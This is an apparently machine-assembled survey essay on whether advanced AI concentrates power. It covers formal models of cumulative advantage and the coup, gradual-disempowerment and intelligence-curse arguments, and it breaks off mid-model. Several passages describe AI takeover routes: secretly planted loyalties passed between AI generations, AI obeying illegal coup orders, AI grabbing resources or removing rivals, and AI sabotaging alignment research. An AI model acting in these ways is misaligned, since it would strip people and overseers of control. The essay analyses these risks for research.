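# Does optimisation by advanced AI concentrate power? Formal models, informal arguments and evidence

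## What is claimed, and the mathematics needed to state it

In discussions of artificial intelligence, power concentration means a rise in the share of total power held by the few strongest actors, which can be people, firms, states, groups or AI systems. Many economists, philosophers and AI researchers worry that advanced AI will cause such a rise. A common reason they give is that optimisation produces a few winners, as firms maximise profit, states maximise security and AI systems maximise the objectives people set for them. The question is whether this conclusion follows, and from which assumptions.

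Writers on the subject defend at least four claims, roughly in rising order of strength:

1. Possibility: advanced AI makes extreme concentration of power possible.
2. Instability: an even distribution of power is unstable, so a small lead grows.
3. Convergence: most starting points end in concentration.
4. Irreversibility: once power has concentrated, nobody can undo it.

To support a possibility claim, it is enough to show one workable path to concentrated power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) holds that almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or person. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the path is a coup, which even one person might carry out in an established democracy once loyal AI systems can replace the soldiers and officials whose support is now needed. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial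 Intelligence*, sees a threat of concentrated global power alongside AI's promised gains in productivity. One can accept the possibility claim and still think the outcome improbable, as Carvalho (2025) does in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* by treating it as a tail risk.

The instability claim usually rests on feedback. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state with an initial lead in AI could use it to develop the next generation faster, upsetting the balance between states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and claims both convergence and irreversibility. It attributes to AI "compounding advantages that systematically eliminate competition over time", and calls the resulting concentration "nearly impossible to reverse once established".

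*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives three reasons why concentrated power could be irreversible: strikes and uprisings lose their force when machines do the work and the fighting, an AI-run government could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and a single world power would face no outside rival. It also allows that power might stay distributed by default, for instance if automating AI research produces only weak feedback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects to inferring permanence from concentration without explaining why the available means of correction would fail.

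### Power and its concentration

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out its own will despite resistance. Formal models represent power as a number. For example, *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) treats power as an asset that players accumulate at a cost and that raises their chance of winning conflicts over resources.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, also start from Weber. Their definition of the extreme case has three parts. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power. That actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. The disempowerment must become structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They list several routes to entrenchment: a leader who no longer needs a ruling coalition, a population whose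 labour and military service no longer matter, a capability lead that shuts out challengers, values fixed in AI systems, and dependence on the technology.

A monopoly alone does not meet this definition. Most formal models cover only the acquisition of power. In models that divide a fixed total, the disempowerment of everyone else follows, since one actor's gain is another's loss. Outside such models, an actor can lose share without losing welfare. In Mohseni's (2026) *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, humanity and AI split one unit of resources. Humans with share $x$ get a payoff of $1 - e^{-sx}$, where $s$ is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans held everything and $s$ was 1, so to be as well off as before they need $sx = 1$, a share of $1/s$. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans could lose nine tenths of them and be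 no poorer. They might not keep the remaining tenth, however, because bargaining in Mohseni's model guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining broke down.

To say that power has concentrated, one also needs a measure. The simplest is the largest share. Another is the sum of the squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Its inverse is the effective number of actors: the number of equal actors that would give the same index. Here are four ways to divide power among four actors:

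| Shares (%) | Largest share | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 40, 40, 10, 10 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.9 |

The two middle rows have the same largest share, but their effective numbers differ because one has a single front-runner and the other has two dominant rivals.

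Neither measure specifies what to count, and the result depends on that choice. A study of supply-chain chokepoints, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies one index to every layer of the AI industry and finds that concentration rises upstream from the models. Furthest upstream, the relevant actor is a country with a near-monopoly on refining, not a firm. Power in Weber's sense is even harder to quantify. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite measure of how far different actors can shape the AI ecosystem, but it covers only the theoretical framework, which is the first of ten steps in the standard handbook on composite indices.

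### Three processes that go by the name of optimisation

To optimise is to choose actions that maximise an objective. In arguments about AI and power, the word covers at least three processes, which differ in who chooses the actions.

Actors may consider their own power when they optimise. In Papazyan's model, players weigh the cost of gaining more power against the conflicts it would help them win. The main result is that in large enough societies, power then "generically" becomes concentrated in a few players. The model does not depend on AI, but AI would matter if it changed the cost of gaining power or the odds of winning conflicts.

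AI systems may maximise goals that people assigned to them or that training instilled by accident, and these goals need not include power. In Mohseni's model, the AI's output is proportional to the resources it holds, so it has reason to acquire resources whatever it is trying to produce. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly assume in *The Polarity Problem* that a sufficiently powerful AI would find it useful to remove any agent able to block its plans. An AI that does exactly what its operators intend can also concentrate power, but in the operators' hands.

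Selection differs in that it can concentrate power without anyone aiming to. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that the best financial returns in an AI economy may go to those who pool as much capital as possible and delegate decisions to a few human or AI agents. If so, these pools would outgrow other holdings of capital, however much individual investors preferred a dispersed economy.

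Getting one AI system right would address the worry about AI goals but not the worry about selection among AI variants. Mohseni treats the two separately. When the AI's goals are insatiable, the degree of alignment (the weight the AI gives to human welfare) needed to keep humans as well off as before approaches perfection as capability grows. When variants that keep more resources for themselves also spread faster, alignment lasts only as long as someone reliably sanctions the misaligned ones, for instance developers who retire them or customers who leave.

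Power can also concentrate without any optimisation, so a proof that it concentrates does not show that optimisation is the cause. In *Mean field model of a game for power* (Karataieva, Koshmanenko and colleagues, 2018), each actor has a fixed willingness to fight and makes no choices, yet one actor ends up with all the power from almost every starting point.

### Fixed points, basins and saddles

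A ball on a hilly surface with plenty of friction can rest at the bottom of a bowl, on the top of a dome, or at the middle of a mountain pass. All three are fixed points, meaning that a ball left there stays put. If nudged in the bowl, the ball rolls back, so that fixed point is stable. On the dome, it rolls away whichever way it is pushed, so that point is a repeller. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) defines a repeller, more generally, as what would be an attractor if time ran backwards. On the pass, which is a saddle point, the ball returns if pushed up towards either peak and escapes if pushed down towards either valley. The basin of attraction of a bowl is the set of all places from which a ball ends up in it.

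For distributions of power the "position" is the list of shares. Take the model of Karataieva and colleagues with three equally belligerent actors. At every step an actor's share $p$ becomes

$$p' = p \cdot \frac{1 + p}{1 + L},$$

where $L$ is the sum of the squared shares, the same index as in the table above. An actor gains if its share exceeds $L$ and loses if its share falls short. This system has seven fixed points of three kinds:

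- At the even split, one third each, any small deviation grows by a factor of 1.25 per step. The even split is a repeller.
- At a two-way tie, with shares of one half, one half and zero, a gap between the two leaders grows by a factor of 4/3 per step, while any small share in the third actor's hands shrinks to 2/3 of its size. Each of the three ties is a saddle.
- When one actor holds everything, small shares in the other actors' hands halve at every step. These three points are stable.

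Suppose three actors start with 46, 44 and 10 per cent. After two steps the weakest actor has dropped to about 6 per cent, which moves the system towards the saddle at a two-way tie, but the gap between the leaders has widened from 2 points to 3.6, which moves it away.

Some writers compare a balanced distribution of power to a saddle. In this model, the comparison fits a balance between two surviving actors after the third has been eliminated. An even split among all three is less stable than a saddle, since no small disturbance of it dies away. With only two actors whose shares sum to one, a saddle cannot occur, because the shares can vary in only one dimension and a saddle needs at least two.

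The convergence claim can be stated exactly in terms of basins, the sets of starting shares that lead to the same outcome. Karataieva and colleagues prove that when equally belligerent actors start with different shares, the one with the largest share takes everything. The exceptions are exact ties for the largest share, which make up a vanishingly small part of all possible starts. Mathematicians call a result "generic" when it holds outside such a negligible set.

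The instability of an even split and convergence to concentrated power are logically separate. An even split can be a repeller while the system settles nearby, at a mild inequality maintained by taxes or the spread of technology. An even split can also be stable but have a basin of attraction so small that nearly every real starting point lies outside it. Irreversibility requires more than a stable end state, because stability only guarantees a return after a small disturbance. A large disturbance can move the system into another basin, and a change in the rules, such as a new law or a leaked technology, can alter the basins themselves.

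The general test uses eigenvalues. Very close to a fixed point one can usually replace the law of motion by a linear approximation, which stretches or shrinks deviations at a constant rate along certain directions. The eigenvalues are these rates. (They can be complex numbers, in which case the system spirals and the real part is the one to read.) In a model with continuous time:

- if all the real parts are negative, the fixed point is stable;
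- if all are positive, it is a repeller;
- if some are negative and some positive, it is a saddle;
- if any is zero, the approximation may fail to settle the matter.

Models that move in steps have multipliers instead of rates, and a small deviation grows if its multiplier is larger than 1 in size and shrinks if it is smaller. The multipliers at the two-way tie are 4/3 and 2/3, so the tie is a saddle. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) contains a theorem of this form about AI, though it concerns beliefs, not power. If the largest eigenvalue of the matrix describing how much agents trust one another's reports exceeds 1 in size, feedback amplifies itself and some agents never reach the truth.

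"Saddle" has two other technical meanings that can mislead readers. In game theory, a saddle point is a pair of strategies in a zero-sum game where neither player gains by switching strategy. In growth economics, the saddle path is the only path along which forward-looking households bring an economy to its long-run steady state. Both describe where rational agents are supposed to end up, which is nearly the opposite of the unstable balance meant here.

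"Stable" also has more than one meaning. Mohseni counts a mutually beneficial relationship as persistent if, at every point along a path of rising AI capability, both sides stay better off than they would be without each other. This definition concerns a change in the underlying conditions, rather than a small disturbance while those conditions stay fixed. Mohseni also calls a population of aligned AI systems evolutionarily stable if less aligned variants cannot invade it while they are rare.

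What the model proves about exchange with an uncaring AI is fairly narrow. Some division of resources leaves both sides better off exactly when

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h).$$

Here $\theta$ is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human support, $\bar{x}$ is the share of resources that sustains that support, and $x_h$ is the share humans need to be as well off as before. If $\bar{x}$ is 0.2 and $x_h$ is 0.1, exchange can work until the AI keeps 80 per cent of its productivity without human support. The condition does not include the AI's capability. Mohseni explicitly assumes that more capable AI will also be more independent, and the word "unstable" in the paper's title depends on that assumption.

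### What a model has to specify

The sentence "AI tends to concentrate power" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the actors, the quantities that describe their situation (the state variables), how those quantities change (the law of motion), the starting point and the time scale.

The conclusion depends mostly on the law of motion, which is also what researchers know least about. Karataieva and colleagues concede that the law by which conflict redistributes power is in general unknown, and a different law can reverse the conclusion. *The biased interaction game* (2026) simulates 50 agents who, in one experiment, all follow a passive strategy called "utilise". They finish exactly equal, whatever they start with. A more active strategy, "cultivate", tends to raise inequality, and the paper predicts that mixed populations will settle where the two effects balance. The two models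 don't refute each other because they describe different rules of interaction, so anyone making a forecast about AI has to specify which rules AI would bring about.

The choice of actors and state variables can also change the verdict. Power may concentrate among firms within every country while it spreads out among countries. A model that treats humanity as a single party, as most of Mohseni's does, cannot represent concentration among humans. The relevant quantity may also be a length of time rather than a share. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find the common idea that the first power-seeking AI would suppress all later ones underspecified, and restate it in terms of time. In their simplest model, a single AI prevails exactly when the time it needs to attack is shorter than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. It is easier to disagree usefully about these three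 durations than about a phrase like "decisive lead".

A model's treatment of time can affect its conclusions in two ways. First, the length of a step can change the qualitative result. If a policy corrects each gap between actors by two and a half times its size every period, the gap changes sign and grows by half each time, although the same pull towards equality would close the gap if applied continuously. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) studies how a standard model of selection can shift from convergence to instability and chaos when time is divided into steps. Second, the calendar length of a step determines how quickly a lead grows. Near the even split in the three-actor model, a lead takes about ten steps to grow tenfold. The equations do not specify how long a step lasts, so this could take less than a year if a step is a month, or a few centuries if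 it is a generation.

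## Arguments made without a formal model

Most of the case that AI will concentrate power rests on heuristic arguments, whose steps are plausible but which nobody has derived from stated assumptions. In some, a small group takes power on purpose, while in others firms and governments follow their incentives until most people no longer have a say. Writing each argument as a list of premises helps, because the conclusion usually depends mostly on one of them.

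### Deliberate seizure

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the case for deliberate seizure in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In a post announcing *AI-Enabled Coups*, they compare it to the familiar scenario in which a misaligned AI, one whose goals its developers did not intend, seizes power for itself. In their version the AI seizes power for the few people who control it. Spelled out, the argument runs:

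1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power today needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. AI systems will become able to replace them.
3. A small group will control enough of these systems, and the systems will obey it even when its orders are illegal.
4. Someone in that group will attempt a coup.
5. Nobody will be able to stop it in time.

The argument depends most on premise 3. If military AI refused illegal orders, or came from several independent suppliers, a plotter would still need other people's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways in which the premise could come true. Leaders could obtain openly loyal systems, for example robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for conflicts between the two. The head of an AI company could plant a secret loyalty in one generation of AI, which would build it into the next,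 until compromised systems reached the armed forces. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them as a very large workforce. *AI-Enabled Coups* estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain in its use of computation, a single project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030, which would work as many hours as 5 to 50 billion people.

A successful coup may not require much force. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours mentions that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups win when other forces don't intervene. But the profile notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, so these cases are weak evidence of whether other forces would intervene in such a democracy.

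Premise 3 is also the one that policy can most easily change. Among other measures, the authors recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and they think countermeasures could make the risk very low. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, gives a likelihood of about 10 per cent over 30 years, which is a judgement rather than the output of a model. A coup in one country would concentrate power globally only if that country could then dominate the others, which requires a separate argument.

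### Drift without a plot

Nobody needs to seek power in the scenario that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly deliver what people want.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
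3. Competition will push them to replace people with AI, and those who hold back will lose out to those who don't.
4. As institutions come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence will weaken.
5. Losses in one area will cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for instance, can spend the profits on lobbying for rules that let them replace more.
6. Eventually humans will lose control of these systems for good.

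The economy is their clearest example. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. Firms cater to ordinary people because those people have money, which they get mainly by working. If AI does the work, people lose that income and firms have less reason to cater to them. This can start before AI takes over a job, because people who expect machines to replace them have less reason to train for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

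The authors distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Mohseni's arithmetic in the previous section shows that the two outcomes can differ greatly.

The argument depends on a stronger form of premise 2 than the one listed. Kulveit and colleagues hold that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". If elections, courts and legal rights could keep institutions aligned without that necessity, replacing workers would weaken people's influence but not end it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the role of this dependence on people is hard to see because it has always been there. For the same reason, it is hard to check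 whether it matters as much as they think.

Their conclusion also differs from power concentration as defined here. They stress that power may pass to AI systems instead of to a small group of humans. If those systems were numerous and independent, humanity could lose power while the effective number of actors increased.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare AI to oil. Many countries that live off oil or minerals do worse by their citizens than countries with diverse economies, a pattern called the resource curse. The authors expect AI to have a similar effect:

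1. Governments and companies invest in people for two reasons: people bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power, through elections or revolt.
2. Once AI does most of the work, revenue will come from AI.
3. Investing in people will therefore no longer pay.
4. People will also lose the ability to threaten those in power.
5. Powerful actors will stop investing in people, who will be unable to support themselves.

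The argument depends on premise 4, as Drago and Laine's own examples show. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom they cite, attribute such differences to how threatened the rulers felt. Norway, a stable democracy long before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its oil fund. So a government can live off resources and still look after its people if they can vote it out or threaten its hold on power.

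Drago and Laine answer that AI would weaken the threat of revolt, since surveillance could detect plots early and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. Rulers could also withdraw any concession once the danger had passed. Drago and Laine are more hopeful about democracies, which they think are probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. They concede in *The Intelligence Curse* that incentives do not determine everything, because cultures and institutions change slowly.

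They also suggest that the curse would be taking hold if AI companies came to supply as large a share of government revenue as oil does in some countries. Oil supplied about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, whereas corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent in the average rich country in 2022. But Norway has avoided the harm, so this warning sign can appear without it.

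Drago and Laine think AI will advance gradually enough to leave several strong competitors rather than a single winner. They therefore predict that power will shift from the general public to a class of large organisations.

### How the routes combine

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours treats these routes as parts of one process. She discusses power grabs, economic forces and what she calls epistemic interference, meaning anything that stops people from understanding events and organising in response. A group that seizes a government can use it to get richer and to control information. Great wealth buys political influence, which makes seizing power easier. When people are confused about what is happening, they are less able to resist a power grab or the concentration of wealth.

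The combination matters because each route looks difficult alone. A company or country might outgrow the rest of the world, but according to Hadshar it would need to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade, and keep its technology from spreading. No country now produces more than a quarter of world output, and no company produces as much as 1 per cent. Political control over other countries could make up part of the shortfall.

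Almost everyone accepts that wealth and political power reinforce each other to some degree, and they have done so for centuries without producing a single ruler. Hadshar's argument depends on this reinforcement becoming stronger than the forces opposing it. She expects opposition from voters, journalists and rival elites, who have a lot to lose and will fight to keep their influence. She considers extreme concentration likely enough to worry about but far from guaranteed.

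### The step the arguments share

All of these arguments assume that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed something from them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson says that industrialisation helped democracy emerge because an educated, free population made a country more competitive, and that AI seems likely to reverse this. *The Intelligence Curse* gives an older example from work by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron weapons could equip whole armies, and power spread out again.

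The word "need" covers several things, which AI could remove at different times and under different conditions:

| What institutions need | How AI could remove the need | What could preserve people's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | AI does the work more cheaply | Tasks at which people keep an advantage, or for which customers want a human |
| Taxes | Revenue comes from AI companies instead of wages | Broad ownership of AI |
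| Consent | Events outpace elections, and propaganda distorts them | Binding elections, courts and divided government |
| Obedience | Machines replace soldiers and officials | AI that refuses illegal orders, and several independent suppliers |

The coup argument depends mostly on obedience and the drift argument mostly on labour, so evidence for one is only partial evidence for the other. For example, an army could automate early while the economy still ran on human work, or labour could lose most of its value while elections still decided who governs.

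The argument also has a gap, because institutions that lose one reason to serve people may still have another. Suppose a government provides schools both because educated workers pay more tax and because voters demand schools. If the first reason disappeared, the schools would close only if the second were too weak to keep them open. The historical record does little to separate the effects of the two reasons, because most industrial democracies have had both at once. Even if institutions did neglect most people, this would leave a few people holding power only if ownership or control of AI were also narrow.

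### Markets, voters and Marx's failed forecast

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, reply that Marx made a similar mistake. He saw real pressures in early industrial society, such as those towards lower wages and the accumulation of capital, and projected them to a crisis. Instead wages rose, inequality fell and political power spread. They credit markets and democratic government, which responded in ways nobody could have predicted in detail.

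Goldstein and Salib argue that early leads need not last. They are responding to worries about a land grab in space, but their reasoning applies equally to a lead in AI. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie built enormous positions in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, and an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent a substitute. If a company still has too much market power, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

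The analogy only partly holds if labour loses its value. Trade changes who uses a resource, but the buyer pays the seller, so the original owner need not become poorer. Income spread widely in the twentieth century because most people had valuable work to sell. If 60 per cent of income goes to labour and the rest to capital, someone who owns half of all capital receives 20 per cent of all income. If labour's share fell to zero, the same holdings would bring in 50 per cent.

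Substitutes are also less certain to emerge for AI than they were for oil. Owning oil fields gave Rockefeller no control over who could invent an alternative to oil, but owning the best AI might give such control if AI did most of the inventing. Challengers could still catch up, as they did in oil, if many models were nearly equal in quality, but they might not if one model were far ahead.

The break-up of Standard Oil is the strongest example, because a court can order a break-up even if workers are not valuable. But the order works only if voters control the government and companies obey it, and anyone who accepts the arguments above will doubt that this would remain true.

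The failure of Marx's prediction is weak evidence for the same reason. Throughout that period, industry needed workers and governments needed taxpayers, so the theory that institutions serve those they need also predicts that conditions would improve. Oil states are a better test because their rulers depend less on workers, and outcomes there vary widely, as Norway and Equatorial Guinea show.

However, Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison with oil states. The economist Beblawi, who developed the theory of such states, applied it to governments that live off income from abroad, typically from a resource the state owns. If citizens own the AI, the government has to collect taxes from them, and they can refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production. Redistribution would also let more people buy a stake in the AI, so the state would depend on a larger group. Goldstein and Salib think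 voters could easily expropriate or regulate even a single private company that owned all AI labour.

The distinction between owning and taxing is a good one, but a state that depends on AI owners has a reason to please them, and this protects the public only if ownership is broad. The expropriation example assumes that a company with the economy's entire AI workforce would accept losing a vote, and *AI-Enabled Coups* is about the case where it does not.

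Goldstein and Salib are less confident about how AI would affect the threat of revolt. In standard models of democratisation, which a later section covers, elites share wealth partly because they fear revolution. Goldstein and Salib say technology might remove this fear, but suggest that cheap, powerful weapons might just as easily strengthen citizens. They add that AI agents with their own goals and little wealth might demand redistribution. The state would then be paying the AI agents to prevent a revolt, and humans would benefit only if they received the same payments.

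Finally, they question whether labour will lose its value at all. Even if AI were better at every task, people could find well-paid work as long as AI had more valuable things to do. But this no longer holds if the supply of AI labour is limited by something people also need to live, such as energy or land.

### Resistance

Another objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only positive feedback, in which each loss of human influence causes further losses, and leave out the negative feedback that would slow or reverse the process. Workers who lose their jobs organise, and parties and unions take up their cause. The expectation of powerful AI can also provoke conflict well before the AI arrives, and Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

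Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived, but argues that resistance to AI could be more effective because many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and better able to organise. The paper's example is the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

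This is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes a passive public, but it does not show that resistance would spread power more evenly. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so the public's main source of economic leverage weakens as automation advances. A violent conflict could also end with a government that has more control than before. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would come early enough and be strong enough, which neither side estimates.

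Jedlička also doubts that the process would be global. The European Union regulates markets heavily and has stronger social protection, China's Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States relies more on voluntary rules. Outcomes could therefore differ considerably between countries. This counts against a uniform loss of human control, but less against a concentration of power between countries, since a cautious country may fall behind a reckless one.

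### Which people would lose power?

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that humanity as a whole could lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the convincing versions of this scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few humans. The notes reason that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems should push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

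The notes accept that this points strongly towards economic concentration among humans, since only a small fraction of people own much capital. Their author doubts that the winners would then lose control too. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers if engineers had solved alignment, and they would meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

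One of the paper's authors replied that someone can keep formal power but lose real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over them. In the same way, AI systems could serve the state as an institution while its human leaders only signed documents. Another commenter objected that British kings resisted losing power. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. The monarchy is therefore a better example of authority becoming ceremonial than of this happening without resistance.

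Gradual disempowerment seems to require AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't actively seek power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that this middle state may not last, because people would use millions of AI systems to research alignment. If those systems were aligned enough to help, each generation would help align the next. If they weren't, they would make little progress, and some might sabotage the work. In the terms of the previous section, there would be two basins of attraction with an unstable region between them. The notes give no equation for this, and acknowledge that the middle state might persist if alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable.

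### What the arguments leave unspecified

Both sides of these debates describe real forces, but their arguments do not establish which forces are stronger, because that depends on quantities the authors rarely estimate.

A verbal account of feedback that gives no rates does not show whether a lead will grow or shrink, because that depends on how strong the feedback is compared with the forces that oppose it. Suppose feedback increases a leader's advantage by 10 per cent a year. If taxes and imitation by rivals reduce it by 12 per cent a year, the lead shrinks. If they reduce it by only 8 per cent, the lead grows at 2 per cent a year and doubles in about 35 years.

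Informal arguments also differ on whether there will be time to respond. Hadshar worries that events could move too fast for elections to have much influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that gradual scenarios unfold slowly enough for people to study them as they happen and respond then. Settling this would require comparing how long it takes for people to lose their bargaining power with how long it takes to pass and enforce new laws.

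An argument that one side is growing faster also needs to show the threshold at which the difference matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they currently need to be.

For power concentration, that threshold is the last moment when people without power could still force a change. Automation may weaken strikes and revolts at different times, and elections could keep working until the armed forces would no longer obey the winner. Waiting for clear evidence is reasonable if at least one of these will still work when the evidence arrives, but none of the authors estimates when strikes, revolts or elections would stop working.

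## Models in which power breeds power

Models of cumulative advantage specify the growth rates that verbal arguments leave out. Each model has an explicit rule that calculates every actor's power at the next step from the power all actors have now. Sociologists call the underlying idea the Matthew effect, following Robert Merton, who observed that scientific recognition goes disproportionately to people who already have it. The outcome follows mathematically from the rule, so the remaining question is whether the rule describes anything real.

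### The game for power

The "game for power" of Karataieva and colleagues, which served earlier to illustrate fixed points, is a clean example. It has $m$ actors whose shares of power sum to one. Actor $i$ holds a share $p_i$ and has a fixed willingness to fight, $c_i$, between 0 and 1. It fights an average opponent, whose share is $r_i = (1 - p_i)/(m - 1)$. Its new share is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,(1 - c_i r_i)}{z},$$

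where $z$ rescales the shares so that they sum to one again.

Under this rule, conflict only destroys power. Each actor loses a fraction $c_i r_i$ of what it holds, and the rescaling then restores the total in proportion to what each actor has left. The model's only feedback is that a strong actor faces weaker opponents on average, so it loses a smaller fraction and gains from the rescaling.

If everyone fights at full intensity ($c_i = 1$), the rule becomes

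$$p_i' = p_i \cdot \frac{m - 2 + p_i}{m - 2 + L}, \qquad L = \sum_j p_j^2,$$

which extends the three-actor rule given earlier to any number of actors, with $L$ again as the threshold for growth. Suppose three actors start with 40, 35 and 25 per cent. Then $L = 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.345$, and the leader's next share is $0.40 \times 1.40 / 1.345$, or about 0.416. The other two move to about 0.351 and 0.232. The runner-up starts just above the threshold and gains slightly, but the threshold itself is rising and passes the runner-up after two steps:

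| Step | Leader (%) | Runner-up (%) | Weakest (%) | Threshold $L$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 43.7 | 35.1 | 21.2 | 35.9 |
| 5 | 52.9 | 33.3 | 13.8 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 82.1 | 15.1 | 2.8 | 69.7 |

The theorem that the strongest of several equally belligerent actors takes everything rests on a fairly simple argument. The ranking of the actors never changes. At each step the ratio between the leader's share and a rival's share $p_j$ grows by the factor

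$$\frac{m - 2 + p_{\max}}{m - 2 + p_j},$$

which is larger than 1 and does not fade as the leader pulls away. The ratio therefore grows without limit.

Actors can share power, but the balance is unstable. If $k$ actors each hold exactly $1/k$ of the power, their shares stay the same until something disturbs them. With $m$ actors, this gives $2^m - 1$ fixed points, counting monopolies. Ten actors have 1,023, of which only the ten monopolies are stable. At any of the others, a slight increase in one tied actor's share makes that actor the strongest starter, so by the theorem it ends up with all the power. Karataieva and colleagues show that, even when actors differ in their willingness to fight, no outcome in which two or more keep some power is stable.

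In one simulation in *The biased interaction game*, 50 agents who started exactly equal were still exactly equal after 2,000 rounds, and the paper concludes that equality is inherently stable. But the simulation never introduced a small inequality between the agents, so it didn't test stability. Exactly equal actors also stay equal forever in the game for power, even though equality there is a repeller, meaning that small differences grow.

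The theorem also does not address speed, which depends heavily on the number of actors. Linearising the rule near an even split shows that a small lead grows by a factor of $1 + 1/(m-1)^2$ per step, where $m$ is the number of actors. With two actors, the lead doubles each step. With ten, it grows by only 1.2 per cent, so a tenfold increase takes about 190 steps, compared with about ten steps for three actors. Growth is slower in large groups because each actor fights the average of all the others, and that average is nearly the same for everyone.

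### Staying out of the fight

The strongest starter is sure to win only if everyone is equally willing to fight. With two actors, the first one wins if its share is above

$$\frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2}.$$

An actor that fights at an intensity of 0.2 against a rival that fights at 0.8 wins from any starting share above 20 per cent. In one of Karataieva and colleagues' simulations, the weakest of ten actors starts with less than 2 per cent and the strongest with about 17 per cent. The weakest never fights, while the other nine fight at full intensity, and it ends up with everything.

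This is a strange model of an arms race, because fighting never benefits the fighter and all shares stay the same if nobody fights. Applied literally to AI competition, it implies that a weak state should sit out the race while its rivals wear each other down. Informal arguments about AI usually assume the reverse, that whoever holds back falls behind. Either could be true of AI. The disagreement is entirely about what competition does to the competitors, and the theorem cannot settle it because it assumes an answer. The actors in the model also cannot change their willingness to fight when circumstances change, a restriction that contest models drop.

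### Adding a force towards equality

Nothing in the game for power pulls shares back together, whereas taxes, antitrust law, leaks and imitation all do so in practice. The following example adds such a force. It is an original illustration, not a published model. Let $N$ actors hold shares $s_i$ that change according to

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = a\,s_i\Big(s_i - \sum_j s_j^2\Big) + t\Big(\frac{1}{N} - s_i\Big).$$

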